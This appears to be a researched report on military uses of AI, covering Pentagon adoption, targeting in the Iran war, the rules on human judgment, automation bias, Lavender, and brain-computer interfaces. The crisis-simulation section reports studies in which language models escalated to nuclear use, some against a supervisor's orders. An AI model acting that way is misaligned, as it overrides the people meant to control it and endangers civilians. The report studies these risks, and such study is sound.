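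Growth was fastest in the first half of 2026. The platform had 1.5 million users in June (Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and almost 1.7 million in early July (Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, still gave the total as 1.7 million, of whom about half a million used AI nearly every day (Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Another official gave a higher figure that same week (Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Mazol's figure is safer because he explained that it counted everyone who had ever used the platform.

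Armed forces and intelligence agencies use frontier models mostly for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff fill in travel forms with ChatGPT, and officials have boasted of using the platform to write reports to Congress. Writing these reports with AI calls for some care, because legislators rely on them to supervise the department and may not know which sentences a person has checked.

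Users disagree about how much it helps. One official told Vincent that he will not look at work his team has not run through AI at least once. Another said that Claude on his home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil had no access to his inbox and he could not build agents on it. A senior official said in April, however, that other staff had already built 100,000 agents.

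The Pentagon uses versions of these models that differ from the public ones, but it has published little about the differences. The changes may include military vocabulary, different instructions and fewer refusals. Anthropic said in 2025 that its Claude Gov models refused less often when handling classified material. Officials plan to extend frontier models from GenAI.mil's unclassified network to secret and top-secret networks. Harper reported that Mazol told a conference that computing power limits how far the department can adapt the models, because it can't train them on classified data in commercial data centres.

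Much of this expansion follows the AI strategy that Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, in the same memorandum in which he demanded the any-lawful-use clause. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender* quotes his call for an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". This means redesigning military work around what current models can do, instead of adding a model to existing routines. Hegseth set up seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil, drone swarms and AI agents for battle management, and asked for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release.

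Thirty days is very little time to test a model for work in which errors can kill people. Hegseth openly accepted this, writing that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, in which a model does not reliably do what its users intend. The office meant to promote responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February, and officials told government auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*.

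### Venezuela and Iran

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation. The newspaper cited unnamed sources, and neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has said publicly what Claude did. It could have helped to plan the raid or just summarised a few documents for an analyst.

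Officials have said much more about Iran. The war, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day, according to US Central Command figures cited by NDTV. Terrill reported that defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day.

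These figures show the pace of the bombing and confirm that Maven played a part in it. They do not show how many targets the software found, since American planners had studied Iran for decades and must have started with long target lists. They also do not show how many strikes hit what the planners thought they were hitting.

The evidence about the language model is weaker. The Washington Post reported in March, citing unnamed sources, that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Michael's remarks in September give this some indirect support. He said the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", and that Maven had since switched away from Anthropic. If Maven's users had a frontier model in the first days of the war, it was almost certainly Claude. The public still does not know how many of the 13,000 targets Claude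 helped to choose, how often officers rejected its suggestions, or whether it made errors that they missed.

### Intelligence work and cyber operations

Intelligence agencies collect far more speech and text than their staff can read. Before language models, analysts searched it mostly by keyword, so a search for "launcher" would miss a caller who referred to one as "the tractor". A frontier model can translate the call, summarise it and compare it with thousands of others by meaning. It may also miss a joke, mistake a dialect word or state a guess as confidently as a fact, so an analyst needs to check the recording before anyone acts on the model's output.

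The CIA said in 2023 that it was building a chatbot to help analysts search and summarise public material. The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported in March 2025 that Israel's Unit 8200 had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Such a model could answer questions about a whole population, so it could be used to watch everyone else as well as to find an armed group.

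A model can also produce secret information by combining records. With access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, it could work out which units will be unready for battle in two months, although no single document contains that assessment. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, gave this example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The problem is real despite his commercial interest, because an agency that protects each document separately may leave the combined assessment unprotected.

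The Pentagon is also due to start a small trial of an Air Force system that uses AI to automate classification decisions, within six months of a memorandum in October (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Until now, specially designated officials have made these decisions, and they have made many errors and tended to classify too much. The department has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Automation could release information that the public and allied forces should have had years ago, but it could also expose a real secret before anyone noticed.

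In cyber operations, models can read code, look for flaws and sort through alerts. Cyber Command's new system of agents will let staff query data from many sources through a single language-model interface, according to AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, which describes a GAO report. The Marine Corps is testing agents to help small units make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters. Measured results are rare. MeriTalk reported that the head of a Pentagon task force said an agent cut one cyber task at the Army's 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. His own team had built the agent, and he gave no error rate.

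### Model advice in simulated crises

A staff officer who asks a model for options in a crisis may get more aggressive advice than a colleague would give. Researchers have tested this by having models play national leaders or advise them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test. In each game, one model controlled all eight imaginary countries, which dealt with one another for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began in peace. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

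Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

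Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's actions to it, once from a smaller nuclear attack and once from a final warning. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions.

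Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 far more likely to use battlefield nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. Still, a tester who ran only open-ended games would have thought the model far more cautious than it was.

In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from American and Chinese developers for single recommendations in 151 scenarios, instead of having them play whole games. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Every model recommended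 an actual strike less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they counted different things. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games in which a model used a nuclear weapon at least once. The games averaged about 16 turns, and the opponent was often escalating too. A small chance of nuclear use on each turn can add up to a large chance over a long crisis.

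For a staff officer, the second study's more useful finding is that the answers were unstable. All five runs of a crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Models also recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea but 10 per cent when advising the United States, although some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

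These games do not closely resemble real staff work. A planner usually asks a narrower question, such as which roads can carry a fuel convoy, and several people edit the answer before a commander sees it. The models in the games decided alone, from a short fictional briefing, and a game with a winner may itself encourage aggression. Models' answers can be less alarmist when the events are real. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) found that current models asked to analyse the Iran war as it unfolded did not predict catastrophe by default, although forecasting a war is a different task from choosing what to do in one.

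Simulations also provide little evidence about whether people would do better. In an earlier US-China wargame, models were sometimes more aggressive than national-security experts, but neither 2026 nuclear study gave people the same problems. The Pentagon's versions, with different instructions and access to classified files, might also behave differently. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing models as organisations have set them up, and studying whether a model's tendencies change people's decisions. Until someone does that, an officer can at least ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answer changes.

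## Whether human operators can check what the machine recommends

American policy relies on commanders and operators to catch a machine's mistakes before anyone fires. The main rule, in Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment." The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. That judgment is little use if an officer has only seconds to decide, sees only the software's own evidence, or cannot safely say no.

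### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The latest public version of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets rules for designing weapons with autonomous functions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see what the system is doing, and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt an operator for more instructions. Engineers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it, and test it again when the software changes. The armed services must train operators in its capabilities and limitations.

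A new autonomous weapon usually needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops can use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Emil Michael, who holds the research post, is also responsible for getting new technology to the forces quickly.

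Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive defines "failure", "fielding" and "operator" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. The phrase was also central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, as the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out, so changing it would have had diplomatic consequences. One practical argument for flexibility is that a ship's crew with seconds to stop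 a missile cannot make the same checks as a planner with a day. But without a minimum standard, it is hard to show that a commander who allows ten seconds per target has broken the rule.

The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines mainly as attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a farmer's lorry because software has labelled it a missile launcher. The officer intended to hit that lorry, so the definition arguably leaves out the kind of error that a human check is supposed to catch.

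The directive covers some decision-support software. A weapon whose own software points out possible targets, or ranks the ones an operator has selected, must meet the rules on design and testing but does not need the senior review. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and this probably exempts software that ranks targets on a screen at headquarters, even if an officer sends the first one straight to a missile battery. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-run targeting chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring such software under the directive.

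In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked how he would limit the danger if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version appears to have become public by early December. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Congress was considering its own rules.

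The military has already revised its unpublished doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg obtained the April 2026 text, as reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The text describes a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, whereas today people start them. It also tells commanders not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may be current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it.

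### Time, information and freedom to refuse

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of members of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI in September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Military Times reported. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the time, the information or the ability to challenge the system.

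Mysyshyn said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. This speed helps a crew under attack, but an officer checking a parked lorry may need to watch the drone film, read the original reports and find out how old the map is. If the film is unclear, the officer may need another drone flight. A commander who sets a 30-second limit in advance leaves no time for most of these checks.

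A useful check also needs evidence that did not come from the machine. An officer who sees a picture of a lorry outlined in red and labelled "missile launcher, 0.82" is likely to look for features that fit the label. Asking a language model to confirm its own summary adds little, because it may repeat the mistake. A new photograph, a recording in the original language or a call to a nearby unit would be more useful.

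The school struck in Minab, Iran, had a website and active social media accounts, so a reviewer could have found it online in a few minutes. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could make this check by comparing each target with public maps and sending any discrepancy to a person. A second machine can therefore supply the extra information, as long as it draws on different data.

A person at the scene can also notice things that no sensor records. The hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Two young men were firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison caught the eye of one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding, but a drone operator thousands of miles away would have seen only two men with a machine gun.

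An American Patriot missile crew had too little time and information when it shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border in March 2003, killing both men on board. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile coming towards the battery. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide and lacked a full picture of the airspace because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew's training had also focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) cite the accident report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, their study of human and AI decisions in national security.

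Freedom to refuse is harder to measure. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but rejecting a doubtful recommendation is an everyday decision that can create problems for the officer who makes it. An approval may take one click, while a rejection may require a written explanation and prompt a call from an impatient superior. If commanders praise units for the number of targets they process, an officer who slows the queue may worry about promotion. A wrong rejection can also get people killed if the lorry really does carry missiles, and the officer may be blamed.

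### A hypothetical day of 1,000 recommendations

Suppose software sends N = 1,000 recommendations to five reviewers in one day. A share p = 0.9 are correct, meaning the target is what the software says it is. The reviewers reject a share c of the wrong recommendations and a share r = 0.05 of the correct ones. These numbers are invented.

The reviewers approve Np(1 − r) = 855 correct recommendations and N(1 − p)(1 − c) wrong ones. The correct share of the approved list is therefore

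p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

| Review | Correct targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Correct share of approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: everything goes through | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Weak: c = 0.1 | 855 | 90 | 90.5% |
| Strong: c = 0.7 | 855 | 30 | 96.6% |

Strong reviewers stop 70 of the 100 wrong attacks. Weak reviewers stop only ten and also reject 45 correct targets, so the list they approve is hardly better than the one they received. Their 55 rejections could still convince an observer that they were checking carefully. Reviewers who rejected 5 per cent of the list at random would reject almost as many, and the remaining list would still be 90 per cent correct.

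Five people working eight hours without breaks have 2,400 minutes in total, or 2.4 minutes for each recommendation. Having two people check everything would cut that to 1.2 minutes each. If both still caught 70 per cent of errors and their mistakes were unrelated, nine wrong targets would get through instead of 30, but they would also reject about 88 correct ones. In practice they would probably miss many of the same errors, because both would be looking at the same picture and score.

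Better software could help more than better reviewers. If 99 per cent of the recommendations were correct, weak reviewers would approve nine wrong targets, compared with the 30 that strong reviewers approve when 90 per cent are correct. But during a war nobody knows what share of the recommendations is correct. That share may fall if an enemy starts hiding launchers in farm lorries, or if the fighting moves to a city unlike any in the training pictures. Reviewers who have stopped looking closely may not notice the change.

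### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured it with students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had an automated aid that told them when to act, while others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had told them the gauges were always right.

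Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, but still gave the right rating only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent when it was right.

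Language models may be especially persuasive because they give reasons in fluent prose. Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The study was small, but it suggests that a short course does not fully protect people from being misled by bad advice.

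*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias and better calibrated in its views of AI. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result gives some support to the Pentagon's confidence in its officers, but a survey or laboratory task cannot reproduce the fatigue and pressure from superiors that officers face weeks into a war.

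The West Point study also notes that a military can misuse decision-support software without any operator showing automation bias. Senior officers might adopt a poor system, or set a pace that makes checking its recommendations impossible. An experiment on individuals would not detect these failures, so the study suggests laboratory experiments on teams.

More accurate software can also be harder to check, because people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. If the software's error rate fell from one in ten to one in 100, reviewers might well catch a smaller share of the errors. They would probably still approve fewer wrong recommendations overall, but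 the drop would be smaller than the software's test results would suggest.

### Lavender

The most detailed public account of officers approving machine recommendations in war concerns Lavender, software that Israel reportedly used to find targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated how likely a person was to belong to an armed group.

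According to the investigation, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand early in the war and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then let officers use the list without examining the underlying intelligence for each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, the five hypothetical reviewers would finish 1,000 names in 67 minutes. They might notice if a woman was using a suspect's phone, but not if the suspect had given it to his brother.

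The Israeli army denied this account. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful.

Outsiders cannot confirm either version. The officers spoke anonymously and may have seen only their own part of the work, while the army has an obvious interest in denying the claims and has not released the records. Both sides agree that software combined information about people and that officers had to approve the targets, so the dispute is mainly about whether those officers really checked them. Computer logs showing which files each officer opened, and for how long, would do much to settle that question.

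The investigation also reported that commanders permitted attacks expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. The army disputed this too. If it is true, even a perfect check of every name would have left those civilians in danger. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the Lantos commission that when commanders decide how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within that limit.

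### Whether people do better without AI

Armed forces often have to rely on people much less prepared than the careful, rested, fully briefed officer with whom critics sometimes compare military AI. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, said that human error was the main cause and that fatigue and the pace of operations had contributed. The crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the list of protected sites, and mistook the hospital for another building. A simple automatic check of the target against that list might have stopped the attack.

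The best argument for AI in targeting is that software does not get tired and can compare a new photograph with hundreds of old ones. Feldstein told the commission that AI can help people verify intelligence, notice changes in images and decide which incoming missile to stop first. The White House memorandum says that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians, but it gives no figures.

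A lower error rate may still mean more errors if the software increases the number of attacks. Suppose a team without AI picks 100 targets and gets 20 wrong. The weak reviewers in the earlier example, who use AI, approve 945 targets and get 90 wrong. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but the number of wrong attacks has more than quadrupled. Whether civilians are safer therefore depends on whether commanders use the time they save to check each target more thoroughly or to attack more targets.

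The Pentagon could settle much of this argument with its own records. For every recommendation, investigators would need to know what the software proposed, what else the reviewer looked at, how long the review took, and what was really at the site. They would need the same information for rejected recommendations to calculate r. They would then have to compare similar operations with and without AI, measuring both the share of attacks that went wrong and the total number of civilians harmed.

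Exercises would give cleaner results, because the organisers know the right answers. Officers could work through similar cases with and without AI, some with ten minutes per case and others with 30 seconds. If officers caught more errors with AI even under time pressure, the argument for using it would be much stronger.

Such data may be slow to arrive. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had stopped funding its platform for data on civilian harm. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the Lantos commission that the military has limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to attacks on civilians. She wants the annual report on civilian casualties to record whether AI played a part in each incident. Joseph Chapa, the former officer who studies military ethics, warned that some complex systems are hard to audit afterwards, so the record has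 to be made at the time.

### Training, rotation, delays and planted errors

Training is the easiest remedy for an army to adopt. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to create a course on AI's abilities and limits, and Chapa asked for special training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems. The doctors in Pakistan are a reason to doubt that lectures will be enough. Practice with real failures should help more. An officer could spend a morning reviewing 50 old recommendations, ten of them wrong, and then hear an explanation of every error he or she missed. Instructors would need new examples after each major software update.

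Rotating reviewers reduces fatigue. European airport rules normally limit security staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening because attention falls quickly in a repetitive search. A targeting unit could set similar limits, but it would need more trained reviewers or have to accept fewer targets. Some armies have also studied monitoring operators' brains for signs of fatigue, but a fixed shift is cheaper and easier to enforce.

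A forced delay gives reviewers time they might not otherwise take. Software could keep the approval button locked for two minutes, or hide its own label until the officer had looked at the picture and recorded a first opinion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested similar designs with 199 people in 2021. Participants followed wrong AI advice less often with these designs than when the software simply explained its advice. They tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so officers in a hurry would probably look for ways round them. Delay makes little sense for a crew defending a ship from a missile, but it is much easier to justify for a fixed target such as a building.

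Planted errors would show whether the other remedies work. Airport-security agencies already add false images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real luggage to see whether staff notice them. A targeting unit could do the same with recommendations it knows to be wrong, provided the software removes every one before it can reach a weapon. If reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, c would be about 0.7, although with so small a sample the true figure could easily lie between 0.56 and 0.81. Several days of tests would narrow the range. The planted errors would have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because a reviewer who catches a hospital labelled as a tank might still miss a mislabelled lorry.

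## How neural implants and augmented interfaces work, and what armies have tested

Military researchers have spent decades looking for a more direct connection between operators and machines than a screen and keyboard. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) read brain signals through sensors on the head or a neural implant, and some also send signals to the brain. Augmented interfaces, such as mixed-reality headsets and muscle-sensing wristbands, require no surgery and don't read signals from the brain or send signals to it. Paralysed volunteers have flown simulated aircraft using implants, but no armed force has publicly reported putting one in a healthy soldier.

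### From brain signal to command

Suppose an operator wants to turn a drone left using a brain-computer interface (BCI). *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Pentagon's research office, divides the BCI's work into acquiring the signal, cleaning it, extracting useful features, classifying them and transmitting the result.

Neurons communicate through electrical pulses. When an operator imagines moving his left hand, the pattern of pulses changes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Sensors pick up the tiny voltages, and a computer measures them hundreds or thousands of times a second.

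The raw signal is full of interference. On the scalp, a blink or a clenched jaw produces a larger voltage than the brain does, and nearby power cables add a steady hum. Software filters out the hum and discards the moments that a blink has spoiled. Cleaning the signal is much harder in a moving vehicle than in a laboratory where a volunteer sits still.

The computer then reduces the cleaned signal to a short list of numbers, called features. With an electrode inside the brain, a feature may be the number of pulses in the last fiftieth of a second. With scalp sensors, it may be the strength of a rhythm of about ten cycles a second, which weakens when a person imagines moving a hand.

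The decoder translates the features into a command. Engineers train it for each user by asking him or her to imagine particular movements on cue while the computer records the result. In a simple decoder that steers a cursor or a drone, the speed in each direction is a weighted sum of the features:

v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a feature and each w is a weight set during training. A decoder that chooses between separate commands scores each one and picks the highest. A cautious designer makes it do nothing when no score is high enough, because otherwise a passing thought could move the drone. Electrodes shift and brain signals vary from day to day, so most decoders need regular retraining.

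Finally, the operator sees the drone turn and corrects it if it turns too far. This feedback teaches the operator which mental efforts work best. A delay of even half a second makes steering difficult, because the operator keeps correcting an error the drone has already fixed.

### Sensors on the scalp, in a vein and in the brain

Emanuel and colleagues say that the quality of the signal rises directly with the invasiveness of the device.

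| Position of the sensors | What they record | Main medical risks |
|---|---|---|
| Scalp | Blurred activity of very large groups of neurons | Skin irritation |
| Inside a blood vessel | Combined activity of neurons near the vessel, clearer than on the scalp | Blood clots, damage to the vessel, difficult removal |
| Surface of the brain | Activity of small patches of the brain | Surgery through the skull, infection, bleeding |
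| Inside brain tissue | Pulses from single neurons | The same surgical risks, plus tissue damage and scarring |

The usual way to record brain activity from the scalp is electroencephalography (EEG), which hospitals have used for decades. It is cheap and safe, but the skull blurs the signal. DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* describes EEG as too imprecise and not portable enough for advanced work outside the laboratory.

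The American company Synchron implants electrodes without opening the skull. Doctors pass a mesh tube carrying the electrodes through the jugular vein to a large vein beside the brain's movement area. Synchron reported in 2024 that the device had caused no deaths or permanent disability in six patients over a year. That is encouraging, but six patients are too few to rule out rare complications.

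Penetrating implants give the best signal, but they can lose it. The body may react to an electrode as a foreign object, and DARPA warns that this immune response can degrade the sensor over time. Electrodes can also move. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its device in its first volunteer in January 2024, and within weeks many of the device's fine threads slipped out of his brain. Engineers restored his control of a cursor by changing the decoder to make better use of the remaining electrodes, but a pilot could hardly wait for such a repair during a flight.

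Only about 50 people had received an implanted brain-computer interface by late 2024, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface*.

### Passive, one-way and two-way devices

A passive brain-computer interface (BCI) monitors the brain but does not carry out commands from it. Sternstein (2026) reported in *AI-powered military neurotech* on a $1.2 million Air Force study of headphones with EEG sensors, made with the company Neurable. Gielas, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, suggests in a post for the Red Cross that such a device could detect an overloaded soldier and pass a decision to a calmer one. It would have to be reliable to be worth wearing, since alertness is an imperfect sign of whether an officer will approve the right target.

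Another passive method uses the brain's brief response when a person sees a machine make a mistake. Gielas notes that researchers have used this response experimentally to correct robots. The method could help an operator stop a drone that was turning the wrong way. It would do much less against automation bias, because an officer who believes a wrong label hasn't noticed the mistake.

A one-way BCI carries information in a single direction, usually from the brain to a machine. A two-way device also sends signals back. With a two-way prosthetic arm, the user moves the hand by thinking and feels how hard it is gripping. A drone operator might feel an obstacle on the left as a touch on the left hand. Two-way devices are hard to build partly because the pulse that stimulates the brain can drown out the far smaller signals the device is meant to record.

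The most extreme proposal is for commanders to control soldiers through their implants. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, lists commanders sending orders directly to a soldier's brain or regulating his emotions among the more speculative uses. Emanuel and colleagues imagined that by 2050 a network of light-emitting threads under the skin would similarly move a novice's limbs through an expert's task. Doctors can use electrical stimulation to make a muscle twitch or lift a patient's mood, but neither comes close to making a person carry out an order.

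### Speed and accuracy

Researchers often measure a BCI by the information in each selection the user makes:

B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

B is the number of bits per selection, N is the number of possible commands, and P is the probability that the decoder picks the command the user meant. The first term is the information in an error-free selection, and the other two subtract the information lost to errors. The formula assumes that the user needs every command equally often and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong commands.

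Suppose a drone has four commands (left, right, up and down) and the decoder is right 90 per cent of the time. If the decoder were always right, each selection would carry 2 bits. Errors reduce this by 0.63 bits, to 1.37. At one selection every two seconds, the rate is about 41 bits a minute. A decoder that only guessed would be right 25 per cent of the time and would carry zero bits.

A decoder that gets 90 per cent of commands right can still be unreliable, because the chance that it gets ten in a row right is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 per cent. To get ten right 95 per cent of the time, it would need to be 99.5 per cent accurate on each.

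One remedy is to make the operator select every command twice, and to act only when the two selections agree. If the errors are unrelated, both selections are right 81 per cent of the time and wrong in the same way 0.33 per cent of the time. This means that 99.6 per cent of accepted commands are correct, and ten in a row are correct 96 per cent of the time. But each command takes 4.9 seconds on average instead of two, because the operator has to select it twice and try again whenever the selections differ.

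Ordinary controls are hard to beat. A typist who makes 200 keystrokes a minute on 27 keys, with 98 per cent accuracy, scores about 900 bits a minute by the same formula. Real text carries less information because its letters are partly predictable. For joysticks, Soukoreff and MacKenzie's 2004 review of pointing tests found roughly 100 to 150 bits a minute. Their formula uses the target's distance and size, so the comparison with a BCI is only approximate.

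Implants do much better than the four-command example. Neuralink said in 2024 that its first volunteer reached 8 bits a second in a cursor game, or 480 a minute, while its own engineers managed about 10 a second with a mouse. In 2025, Jude and colleagues reported that a paralysed volunteer typed 110 characters a minute by trying to move their fingers on an imaginary keyboard. The same year, Wairagkar and colleagues turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into an artificial voice almost instantly, although listeners often could not make out the words.

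The 2025 result closest to military work came from Willsey and colleagues, who let a paralysed man steer a virtual drone through an obstacle course by trying to move his fingers. The researchers report that his control was about six times better than in an earlier study with scalp sensors. Such results are an important advance for people who can't use their hands, but they don't show that a healthy pilot would fly better with an implant than with a joystick.

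Many speech BCIs also use a language model to choose the most likely sentence from an uncertain signal. This works well for conversation, where most sentences are ordinary. It is riskier for military orders, because the software could replace a rare instruction with a common one that sounds similar.

Supporters of military BCIs expect them to save time. Gielas writes that they might cut milliseconds or even seconds from a soldier's response to a threat by starting an evasive manoeuvre before his hand moves. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) quotes Al Emondi, who ran the agency's non-surgical programme, predicting conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing technology. He argued that a better interface would let commanders stay "meaningfully involved".

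This argument is reasonable for a pilot dodging a missile but weak for an officer checking a target. If the officer spends 2.4 minutes thinking about a recommendation and one second clicking, removing the click saves less than 1 per cent of the time. Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech, estimated in 2024 that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, however much their senses take in. If they are right, a faster connection from the brain to a machine would bring little benefit. Mantellassi and Madziwa also warn that faster exchanges with an AI system could leave less time for human thought and give the algorithm more influence over the decision.

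### DARPA's work with implanted volunteers

DARPA began its Revolutionizing Prosthetics programme in 2006, when many American soldiers were losing limbs to roadside bombs. Its implants let patients control and feel an artificial arm and fly a simulated aircraft (Scholl, Bar-Kochba and colleagues, *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development*, 2021).

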